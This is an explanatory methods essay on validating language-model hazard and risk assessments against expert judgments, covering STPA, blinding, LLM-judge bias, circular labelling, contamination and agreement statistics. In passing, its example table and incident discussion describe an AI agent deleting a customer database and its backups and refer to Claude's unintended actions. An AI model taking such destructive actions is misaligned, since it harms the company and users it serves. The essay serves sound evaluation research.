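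The other is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also looks for accidents in which no single part has failed. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain its four steps in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of what controls what. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out how each unsafe control action could come about. A small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios, which is why engineers would like a model to do some of the work.

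For a fair comparison, the experts have to finish their analysis before they see the model's. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from an AI draft think within its categories, doubt hazards that only they have noticed, and spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking what the draft contains. The figure is his estimate and his model of the effect is theoretical, but the concern fits what psychologists have found about people who work with automated systems. If experts started from the model's draft, their list of hazards would overlap with the model's partly for that reason.

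With two independent analyses in hand, the comparison goes as follows:

1. Split each analysis into single hazards, all written in the same form.
2. Remove the names, and have two people match the hazards without knowing whose list is whose.
3. Count the hazards that the lists share, those that the model missed, and those that only the model has.
4. Weight each hazard by its severity, using experts who don't know which list it came from.
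5. Have experts judge whether the extra hazards are real.

STPA makes the splitting easier because every unsafe control action has the same five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the resulting hazard (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*). The team should decide beforehand which parts must match for two entries to count as the same.

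Software can help with the matching, but the results depend heavily on the method. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, compared STPA analyses written by different language models. Matching by identifier produced 100% disagreement when models gave the same controllers different names. Matching by shared words was better, but for most kinds of entry it found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than software that compared meanings. However, software that compares meanings may match "brakes too early" with "brakes too late", which are different hazards described in similar words. It seems safest to let software suggest pairs and have people decide which ones match.

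The next table shows why the count needs to be weighted by severity. An expert and a model each listed five hazards of an AI agent that maintains a company's servers, and a separate group of experts scored each hazard for severity.

| Hazard | Severity points | Expert's list | Model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts a server during working hours | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Fills a disk with log files | 1 | Yes | Yes |
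| Sends an internal report to the wrong team | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves a test account open to the internet | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the customer database and its backups | 12 | Yes | No |
| Runs up a large cloud computing bill | 2 | No | Yes |

The model found four of the expert's five hazards, an overlap of 80%. But it missed by far the worst one, and the four it found account for only 8 of the expert's 20 points, or 40%.

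If the experts accept the cloud bill as a real hazard, there are six hazards in total, and the model and the expert each listed five. They tie by count, but the expert's list covers 20 of the 22 points and the model's covers 10.

The model's score depends on how many points each hazard is worth, which is a judgment. If the experts had given the lost database 5 points instead of 12, the model would have scored 62% of the expert's total. So the team should set the scale before it sees the lists, and report separately whether the model found each of the worst hazards.

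The experts who judge the hazards that only the model listed should also judge those that only the expert listed, mixed in at random. Otherwise they would know that every hazard they were judging came from the model. This also tests the expert's list, which may contain hazards that aren't valid.

A single expert's list is a weak standard. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system, and he considers this legitimate disagreement. At least two experts should therefore write separate analyses, so the team can see how much their lists overlap. If the experts' lists overlap by only 60%, a model whose list overlaps with each of theirs by 80% has done well on coverage, though which hazards it missed still matters.

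### Models against expert hazard analyses

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison among these studies, collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses in the car industry, all about a vehicle that produces drive force when it shouldn't. For each case, engineers had described the hazardous event and who was at risk, then rated how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well people could control it. A lookup table in the industry's safety standard converts those ratings into a risk class. Two safety engineers independently reviewed every case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements.

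Nine language models then worked from the same scenarios, and an LLM judge scored their text from 0 to 1 against the engineers' text. With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk. None scored above 0.20 for hazard logic, which covers whether the chain of causes fits the scenario. The best result for the risk class was a macro-F1 of 0.261, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common classes equally. Checking only the people at risk would have suggested a nearly perfect match.

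The direction of the errors also matters. Engineers had placed some cases in a class requiring special safety measures, and the models rated 14.9% of these as needing none. The share rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues prompted the models to write out their reasoning first.

The LLM judge seems to have ranked the texts much as people would. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated with those of certified engineers at 0.81 to 0.95, depending on the criterion. But the judge's input always identified the engineers' text, and the judge treated that text as the answer, so a model couldn't earn credit for anything the engineers had missed. Wu and colleagues have also put the cases online, so a newer model may score higher because it has improved or because it trained on the answers.

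Overall similarity to an expert's document is a poor measure of quality. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four older models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert-prepared one. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets share a layout and vocabulary, so a worksheet can resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid.

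*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about systems engineering documents. Its researchers chose the AI document that scored as most similar to an expert's, and two people who compared the documents still found distinct ways it failed. They worked independently, but they knew which text came from an AI. That may have made them look harder for faults, just as a doctor who knows that a Doppler ultrasound was positive might look harder for a clot.

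In an early test by Qi and colleagues, ChatGPT analysed an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. Working alone, it found unsafe control actions that were missing from published human analyses, but it also missed some that the humans had found. When experts questioned it at every step, the combined list covered everything in the human analyses and more. Because the experts contributed, that result is little evidence of what the model can do alone. ChatGPT may also have seen the published analyses in training. Two independent expert teams checked the results, but Qi and colleagues still warn that judgments of correctness depend on the judges' backgrounds.

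Some studies ask experts to rate AI analyses without including human ones for comparison. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025) asked product safety professionals to rate ChatGPT's analyses of six consumer products. The professionals liked its brainstorming but found its guidance too generic. Without human-written analyses to rate as well, we can't tell whether they would have said the same about a colleague's work.

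### Removing the names may not blind anyone

If the team puts human and AI analyses side by side without names, the graders may still recognise the AI's. How likely this is depends on who the graders are.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to say whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. Half were human-written, and each of these had an AI counterpart with the same title and a similar length. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. They had no training for the task and no feedback during it. Four people who didn't use language models for writing judged 60 of the articles. They labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, even though their average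 confidence was 4 out of 5.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 readers told human text from AI text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages. All were native speakers with experience of language models.

In other research, people did much worse at this. Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* and concluded that people in general do little better than chance. For texts that readers use to judge the writer's competence, such as application statements and academic manuscripts, average accuracy was 58%, even though many of the readers were experts in the subject. In one study, experienced surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts in their own field only 54% of the time.

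The main explanation seems to be that knowing a subject doesn't teach anyone how language models write. Russell and colleagues' frequent users knew which words the models overuse, and they noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. The non-users suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and they expected an AI to make more grammatical mistakes than people, when it makes fewer. But in Ramos's review, two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

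How well people detect AI also depends on the set-up and on whether they expect an AI. Most of Wang and colleagues' readers saw a human text and an AI text together and had to pick the human one, which is usually easier than judging a single text. Their accuracy still fell to about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. In a small study that Ramos cites, people warned that their conversation partner might be an AI identified it 85% of the time, compared with 52% without a warning.

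The safety team's experts probably use language models every day, and they would know that a model wrote some of the analyses. If they also saw the analyses in pairs, the team should expect them to recognise many of the model's. Hazard worksheets are terse and formulaic, so they may contain fewer clues than a news article does, but the team would have to check whether the experts can still tell which ones the model wrote.

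Some graders may mark down anything they think an AI wrote, while others may trust it more. In Wang and colleagues' study, readers' preferences were evenly split overall, but those who couldn't tell which text was the AI's tended to prefer it.

### When the grader is a language model

Expert graders are expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge to compare written analyses, but the judge may favour different analyses than experts would. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this for literature reviews in *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 experts who had written AI papers, matched them to topics they knew, and showed them pairs of anonymised drafts in random order. In the 904 comparisons between a human draft and an AI draft where the expert preferred one, the expert chose the AI draft 208 times (23%).

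Zhao and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to an LLM judge, which had the opposite preference. They converted each set of choices into chess-style ratings, where a higher number means more wins against stronger opponents.

| Grader | Human drafts | GPT-5.2's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,669 | 1,449 |
| LLM judge | 310 | 2,490 |

A second LLM judge would not have exposed the problem. On overall usefulness, two judges built on different models agreed 75% of the time, while the original judge agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judges share a preference for polished, model-like writing. This is also a reason for caution when members of a simulated expert panel give similar rationales. The experts may have been biased too. People who write AI papers have probably read a lot of AI text, so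 some may have recognised the AI drafts and marked them down for it.

LLM judges can also reward responses for sounding cautious. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which tests whether AI systems notice hidden dangers, automated judges sometimes gave high marks to responses just because they contained safety-related words. Three people with AI safety expertise were stricter with responses that buried the crucial warning at the end of a long, helpful-sounding paragraph. The overall consistency between people and judges was 86.5% on 100 responses, but that figure doesn't show this difference.

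Removing names blinds a language model even less than it blinds a person. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access or list of candidates. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. Two other models named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public.

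Researchers can no longer call an LLM judge blind just because they removed the names, although a judge that can recognise an author when asked may not use that knowledge when it grades. Models mostly identified people whose writing they had probably seen in training, so widely published experts are easier to recognise.

### Hiding the source, and checking whether it worked

The simplest remedy is to put every analysis into a common format. Splitting the analyses into single hazards already does much of this, because a one-line hazard has no introduction or closing paragraph and little room for favourite phrases. But graders then can't see how well the analysis sets priorities, since a warning from the last page of a report looks as prominent as one from the first line. If people will read the model's analyses as whole documents, the team should have some graders score the hazards and others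 score the full text.

Holding all analyses to the same length stops graders from rewarding volume. It is better to set the limit before anyone writes, because cutting an analysis afterwards forces someone to choose what to drop. Matching length alone won't hide the source, though, since Russell and colleagues had already done that.

Neutral rewriting goes further, because one person or model rewrites all the analyses in the same plain style. Russell and colleagues found that paraphrasing didn't hide AI articles from frequent AI users, but they paraphrased only the AI articles. Rewriting the human analyses too at least removes the contrast in style. Differences in content remain, such as the names, dates and figures that Wang and colleagues found more often in human writing. When a person had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 still identified the ideas as an AI's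 in 98% of cases in a sample of Desai and colleagues' texts.

Rewriting can also change what the team is trying to measure. An editor may make a vague description of a hazard more precise, or drop a condition that an expert included for good reason, so someone who knows the subject has to compare each new version with the original. At 15 minutes each, checking 40 analyses would take ten hours.

However the team hides the source, it should ask the graders to guess it and publish how often they were right. If three graders each guess the source of 40 analyses, half of them written by the model, they would get about 60 of the 120 right by chance, and usually between 49 and 71. If they get 100 right, the blinding failed. The range for chance should be somewhat wider than 49 to 71, because one grader's guesses are not independent of each other.

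Graders should guess the source only after scoring, since asking earlier would prompt them to look for signs of AI. A correct guess doesn't prove that style revealed the source. If the model's analyses are worse and graders expect AI work to be worse, they will guess correctly from the quality alone. Asking graders to explain each guess helps show whether they relied on style or quality.

How often graders correctly guess who wrote an analysis also doesn't show whether recognizing the source changed their scores. The team could measure that by showing the same analysis to two groups of graders, labelled as an expert's work for one group and as a model's for the other. Any consistent gap between the groups' scores would come from the label. This requires twice as many graders and some deception, which the team would have to explain to the graders afterwards.

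## Circular validation: when experts and model make the labels together

Blinding stops experts from copying the model's ratings, but a model can shape the reference standard in other ways. If the method under test helped make the standard, the study partly compares the method with itself, which raises the method's measured accuracy. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias.

Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study that tested how well X-rays and CT scans reveal a faulty shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate on the shunt. But the surgeons had seen the images before deciding, so a misleading image could lead to a mistaken operation, which would then count as evidence that the image was right. Pavlou and colleagues consider the choice of standard reasonable because no independent one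 existed. The researchers who ran the study warned that they might have overestimated how many faulty shunts the imaging detects.

Circularity is sometimes harder to spot. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, examined three studies that American courts hear as evidence that trained police officers can recognise drug-impaired drivers. A blood test can show that a driver took a drug, but not that the drug made them unfit to drive. All three studies relied on a standard sobriety test as proof of impairment, but that test was also part of the police method they were supposed to check.

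Developers of AI risk assessments can easily do something similar, because a model is useful at almost every stage of labelling. It can draft the labels, pick out the cases that need a second look, and help write the rubric.

### Experts who edit the model's draft

Suppose the safety team's experts correct labels that the model has drafted. Working separately, the experts and the model would agree on 60% of reports. When the experts see the drafts, they accept the model's label on half the reports and judge the other half for themselves. Agreement is 100% on the first half and 60% on the second, so the team measures 80% overall.

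If *p* is the true agreement and *a* is the share of drafts that experts simply adopt, then:

measured agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

With *a* at one half, a model whose true agreement is 90% would measure 95%. The two models differ by 30 points in true agreement but only 15 points in measured agreement. The team could calculate *p* if it knew *a*, but finding *a* would require some experts to label reports without a draft, and the team could then use those labels instead.

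Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions change labels. Their experiment was preregistered, which means that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. It involved 410 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and over 7,000 annotations. The crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccines and support during the Covid-19 pandemic, and ticked the themes that applied. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them ticked it. Each person took part in only one condition:

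- The control group saw no suggestions.
- A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed under the excerpt as "Suggested tags".
- A third group saw the same list, described as coming from AI.
- A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form.

Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and ran it with a control group on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

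For the New York excerpts, the next table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the crowd also gave. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Votes needed for a label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The formula gives an *a* of 68 to 78% for the top row. This figure is rough because it treats the majority vote as one person's vote, but it is well above the 50% in the example. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

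To see what this does to a model's score, Schroeder and colleagues calculated F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reference standard also contains, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the model gives a theme to 20 excerpts and the crowd gives it to 10, with 6 in common, precision is 30%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.40.

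Averaged over the 20 New York themes, GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its list. Llama's rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons. The largest increase was GPT-4's on health education and support, from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's F1 rose on every theme except life after the pandemic, where it was already 0.81.

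The suggestions also changed the content of the dataset. Without them, the crowd found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when it had GPT-4's list.

A validation study can't defend its labels by arguing that the model's suggestions corrected people's mistakes, because that assumes the model is right, which is what the study is trying to show. The experiment doesn't rule out that the suggestions did correct mistakes. The crowdworkers had shown only low to medium agreement when they worked alone, so there was plenty of room for improvement. They also failed basic comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they hadn't stopped reading.

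The experiment also gives no evidence that drafting labels with a model saves time, which is the usual reason for doing it. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. People felt more confident in their answers when they had suggestions.

Shared drafts also make experts agree more with each other, since they all move towards the same answers. A team that calculates the human ceiling from those labels will think its experts share a clear standard, even though their agreement may come from the draft. The team can avoid this by collecting and locking the experts' own ratings before showing them the draft, as it should before a panel discussion.

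### Approval and agreement

Schroeder and colleagues note that experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but leave the question to later research. They cite a study by Choi and colleagues in which analysts who saw a model's list of topics for a set of texts came up with different topics from analysts who hadn't seen it. That suggests some professionals anchor on a model's output, but it doesn't show how much a model would change a specialist's severity ratings.

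The closest evidence on experienced graders comes from Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. They had models answer questions from business school case studies, and an LLM judge graded the answers against rubrics derived from the instructors' solutions. To check the judge, they asked three experienced case graders to assess the same ten answers. Each grader wrote a rubric before seeing the answer, then graded it, and only then saw the automatic rubric and grade.

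| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic grade within ten points of a grader's own | 40% |
| Two graders within ten points of each other | 46.7% |
| Graders call the automatic grade acceptable or mainly acceptable | 96% |
| Graders prefer the automatic grade or consider it equivalent to their own | 74% |

The graders accepted nearly every automatic grade, although most of those grades were more than ten points from their own. This is fairly reasonable, since they probably knew that other graders would differ from them too. On one answer, the three human grades ranged from 0 to 100%, yet only one grader rejected the automatic grade.

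An expert may find a model's answer acceptable without being likely to have given the same answer independently. On this evidence, the judge's agreement with the human graders was fairly close to their agreement with one another, which was itself low. Ten answers are too few for precise figures, and Patel and colleagues claim only that the automatic and human grades tend to rise and fall together (the correlation was 0.54). If they had asked only for approval, they would have found the 96% approval rate but not the 40% rate of independent agreement.

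The safety team's validation would be circular in this way if it relied on counting how often experts overrule the model in daily use. An expert who overrules 4% of the model's labels has approved the other 96%, but might have labeled many of those differently before seeing the model's answer.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Even after a team locks its experts' labels, the model's answers can influence later corrections. Suppose experts label 1,000 reports independently and the model agrees with them on 800. Experts make mistakes, so the team asks a reviewer who sees both answers to recheck the 200 disputed reports. The reviewer sides with the model on 100 of them. The team changes those labels to match the model and reports 90% agreement instead of 80%.

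A reviewer who tossed a coin would have produced the same increase. Agreement couldn't have fallen, because nobody reopened the 800 reports on which the expert and the model agreed. Some of those labels are probably wrong too, but they won't be corrected because only disagreements are reviewed.

Laboratory researchers call this practice discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, then run a third test only on the samples where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate a test without a perfect standard, notes that experts typically advise against the practice because it gives biased estimates. The FDA's guidance has an appendix on the problems discrepant resolution causes.

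Disputed cases are still worth investigating, as long as the results don't change the score. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, reported the results of extra tests on disputed samples but calculated the panel's performance from the original results.

If the safety team also wants corrected labels, it should review a random sample of the agreements. Suppose it mixes 200 of the 800 agreed reports with the 200 disputed ones, removes all the earlier answers, and has the reviewer label all 400. If the reviewer changes 10 of the 200 agreed labels, or 5%, that implies about 40 changes across the full 800. Corrected agreement is then about 86%, though allowing for chance in the sample it could be anywhere from 83% to 88%. This is a real test because, in another data set, corrected agreement could have come out below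 the original 80%.

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used a similar mixture at the language-learning company Duolingo in *WhoSaidIt*. They had about 195,000 short texts with unreliable labels for traits of the speaker, such as being a parent, which were too many to relabel in full. For each language, one trained person relabelled a sample with roughly two disputed cases for every undisputed one, and made those judgments before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then checked a random selection of labels and some of the remaining disputes, and kept the first person's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

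Sampling this way finds mistakes efficiently, but the scores don't describe the whole collection. The models did much better on the larger set the sample came from, because disputed cases are harder. To estimate scores for the whole collection, a team has to weight the results for disputed and undisputed cases by their real proportions, as the calculation above does.

Letting the model break ties between experts also inflates its agreement with the final labels. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of reports, the model agrees with them on three quarters of those, and the model decides the rest. It then matches 80% of the final labels, but a quarter of those matches are on reports it decided itself. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, a study of tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, avoids this problem by running four tests on every sample and judging each test only against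 the other three.

Using a different company's model as the tie-breaker would help less than one might expect. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, but only 0.44 against the unassisted crowd's. The two models apparently apply the themes in a similar way, so a tie-breaking label from one would often match the other's.

### When the rubric's authors supply the test labels

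Experts can make a test circular without seeing the model's answers if they also designed its instructions. Every rubric leaves gaps, which its authors fill with what they meant. If they explain that meaning in the model's prompt and then label the test cases themselves, high agreement shows that the model applies the rubric as they intended. That is useful, but other experts might have written a different rubric.

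*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same people can fill several of these roles. It tested language models' advice on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, such as how to recover a hacked account. Six researchers with more than ten years of experience in the field wrote a scoring rubric for each question. They could start from a draft by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and could see two models' responses to the question. The person who wrote a rubric then used it to score one response, and a second researcher checked the scores.

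The team next wrote a prompt for an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the judge's scores with their own, read its explanations, and revised the descriptions of the criteria until the correlation stopped improving, at 0.85. Meiklejohn and colleagues don't describe a separate set of scores for checking the finished prompt, so this figure measures how well they fit the judge to their own scoring and may be too high for new questions.

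The damage is probably modest in this case. The revisions concerned criteria on tone and delivery, which are the same for all 450 questions, and it is hard to tailor a few shared descriptions to so many questions. Even after the revisions, the correlation on those criteria was only 0.78, compared with 0.96 on the factual criteria, which the researchers had written to leave little room for judgment.

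Revising until agreement stops rising can do much more harm with fewer cases, as in MIT's pilot with ten incidents. Suppose a team tries 20 sets of instructions that would all agree with the experts on 70% of reports in the long run. If it tests each set on the same 50 reports and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 82% by luck alone, compared with about 74% on 500 reports. Different versions of one prompt tend to make the same errors, so luck would add less in practice. But a team that rewrites its instructions to fix particular errors will also gain points that don't carry over to new reports.

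The team should therefore set aside its held-out cases before anyone writes a prompt, and run only the final prompt on them. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the results, it needs new held-out cases.

If the people who designed the assessment also label the held-out cases, the validation is still circular. The team needs a second panel that had no part in the design. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) convened such a panel to test RubricsTree, a system that scores an AI health assistant's answers against more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. A lead physician and eight health researchers and engineers had developed the criteria, and the panel of six experts rated the answers. The intraclass correlation between RubricsTree and the panel was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an older automatic method. Kappa was 0.787, compared with 0.431.

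Those differences are large, but the second panel wasn't fully independent. Zhang and colleagues call it separate in their main text but "mostly disjoint" in an appendix. Both panels included a physician with about 15 years' experience of tutoring junior doctors, probably the same person. One overlapping member out of six is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but recalculating the results without the physician would have been easy and would have shown readers how much the overlap mattered.

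### When the model has already read the answers

The experts' judgments can also be in the model's training data. For example, Anthropic's published account of Claude's unintended actions includes the company's opinion of how severe they were. If the safety team used those incidents as test cases, a model trained on the published text could match the experts' ratings by repeating that opinion, without assessing the incidents itself.

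Patel and colleagues chose business cases partly because publishers restrict access to them and to the instructors' solutions. They also searched five large public collections of training text for passages from the cases and found no evidence of copying. The search is reassuring but incomplete, since companies train the leading models on collections that outsiders can't search.

Patel and colleagues then compared questions about real companies with questions about invented ones. In finance, models scored 85.9% on the real companies and 70.9% on the invented ones. They suspect that the models had been trained on financial filings and press coverage of the real companies. But in six of the nine disciplines with enough questions to compare, the models did at least as well on invented companies.

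A model that remembers a company's accounts, but not the instructor's answer, is using real knowledge, so its agreement with the instructor isn't circular. But its score may not carry over to a company it has never read about. A risk model could likewise do well on incidents that made the news and worse on the internal reports it is meant to sort.

Meiklejohn and colleagues tried to prevent recall by rewording their questions, which came from Reddit posts. On average, the reworded questions shared only 4% of their three-word sequences with the originals. That makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model could still repeat the advice people usually give in that situation.

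Reports are safer to use if they are unpublished or if experts wrote them after the model's training data ends. The safety team's reports are internal, so the main risk is that the company itself trains on them. If it trains its next model on old reports and the experts' verdicts, perhaps to improve triage, the team can no longer use those reports to test that model. The team should mark its test reports as off limits for training and collect new ones for each new model.

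### When the experts need what the model found

When experts set the reference standard without the model's input, they may miss something important that the model noticed. For example, the model can read every line of a long server log and find the one command that deleted a backup. If three busy experts miss that line, they will mark the report "not high risk", and the model's correct rating will be counted as an error.

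Taylor, Mallett and colleagues (2014) describe the same dilemma in *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial protocol. The trial compares MRI with ultrasound for finding Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, in the small bowel. No single test can settle whether a patient has the disease there, so a panel decides after reviewing six months of records. If the panel sees the MRI and ultrasound results, it may rely on them, which would make the tests look more accurate than they are, but without those results it may get the diagnosis wrong.

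The protocol describes a staged method, proposed by other researchers, in which the panel first reaches an opinion without the tests under study, then sees their results and makes a final decision. Taylor and colleagues thought this would take too much time and too many staff in a trial planned for 334 patients at several hospitals, so they let the panels see everything from the start. As a check, each panel records whether each test result was clear or doubtful, which would reveal a case where a doubtful MRI overrode a clear result from another scan. The trial's statistician and lead investigator also review the panels' decisions on the first 50 patients, and can call for a routine second panel when tests conflict.

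These checks can detect a problem, but they can't show what the panel would have decided without the scans. The trial does use staged disclosure for another question, whether the scans change patients' treatment. A gastroenterologist fills in a form with a diagnosis, a level of confidence and a treatment plan. A radiologist then reveals the findings of one scan, and the gastroenterologist fills in the same form again. They repeat this with another scan four weeks later, and the order of the scans is random.

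Staging should be easier for the safety team than for a hospital, since its experts only have to fill in a short form more than once. It could work like this:

1. The experts rate each report from the original records, and the team locks their ratings.
2. The team shows them the log lines that the model relied on, without its rating, and they rate the report again.
3. The team shows them the model's rating and reasons, and they give a final rating.

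Suppose agreement is 60% at the first step, 72% at the second and 80% at the third. The team should publish all three figures, with the 60% as its measure of how well the model matches independent experts. The next 12 points came after the experts saw log lines they could check themselves, so the model may well have found things they missed. The last 8 points came without new evidence from the logs. The model's reasoning may have persuaded the experts, or they may have deferred to the model.

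Even the second step favours the model, because the model selected which lines to show. To get a corrected standard, the team can combine the important lines found by the experts with those found by the model, remove any sign of their source, and give the full set to a second panel. That panel might reject some labels that the first experts and the model both gave.

The team can also measure deference directly by having the model argue for the opposite rating on some reports where it and the experts agreed, then showing the experts that argument at the third step. If the experts change their ratings almost as often for these arguments as for the model's real ones, deference probably accounts for most of the last eight points. The team will need to explain this to the experts afterwards and should discard any ratings they changed in response to the invented arguments.

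## Choosing a measure of agreement

Once the safety team has independent ratings from its experts and its model, it needs a measure of how well they agree. Researchers often choose a poor one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that allows for chance. He estimated that about 80% had no measure of agreement, an incomplete one, or one that didn't suit the study's design. He picked the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

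The right measure depends mainly on whether the assessment is a category, an ordered score or a number.

### Categories

Raw agreement, the share of cases to which two raters give the same label, is always worth reporting, but as the example of 100 reports showed, it is high whenever both raters seldom mark anything. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

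Chance agreement is what the two raters would reach if each used every label as often as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. In that example, the model compares with any one of the experts like this:

| | Model: high risk | Model: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: high risk | 3 | 7 | 10 |
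| Expert: not high risk | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The model and the expert agree on 93 of 100 reports, so observed agreement is 0.93. The expert marks ten reports as high risk and the model marks three. By chance, both would mark a report as high risk 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003 of the time, and neither would 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.876. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.876) ÷ (1 − 0.876), or 0.44. Two experts agree on 92 reports, but each marks ten as high risk, so their chance agreement is only 0.82 and their kappa is 0.56. The model therefore agrees with the expert slightly more often than a second expert does, but has a lower kappa.

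Kappa doesn't show which way the errors go. If the expert had marked three reports and the model had marked those three plus seven more, kappa would still be 0.44. Investigating seven extra reports would waste some time, but missing seven could leave something dangerous in the queue. The team should therefore publish the table alongside kappa. It should also publish raw agreement, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, because when one label is much more common than the others, kappa can be low even if the raters nearly always agree.

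Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters who both label every case. For three or more raters, Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa, which also works if different people rate different cases, as long as every case gets the same number of ratings.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is an easy test. A model with an independent 60% chance of matching each of three experts would match at least one in 94% of cases.

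### Correlation is not agreement

Suppose the experts score four incidents 1, 2, 3 and 4 for severity, and the model scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1.00 because the model's scores rise in step with the experts', even though the two never give the same score.

If the company escalates every case scored 4 or more, the experts would escalate one incident and the model two. The difference can be much larger in a realistic queue, where most incidents are minor. If the experts give 40 of 100 incidents a 1, 30 a 2, 20 a 3 and 10 a 4, they escalate ten. A model that is always one point higher escalates 30. A model that is always one point lower would also correlate perfectly with the experts, but it would escalate none of the ten incidents they scored 4.

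As with the four raters in *DisaBench*, the gap matters when applying a cut-off but not when deciding which risks to tackle first. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of photographs.

### Ordered scores

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

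weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the square of the distance, so it is 1 for confusing a 4 with a 5 and 16 for confusing a 1 with a 5. In the four-incident example, every pair of scores is one point apart, so the average observed penalty is 1. Pairing the experts' and the model's scores at random would give an average penalty of 3.5. Weighted kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71.

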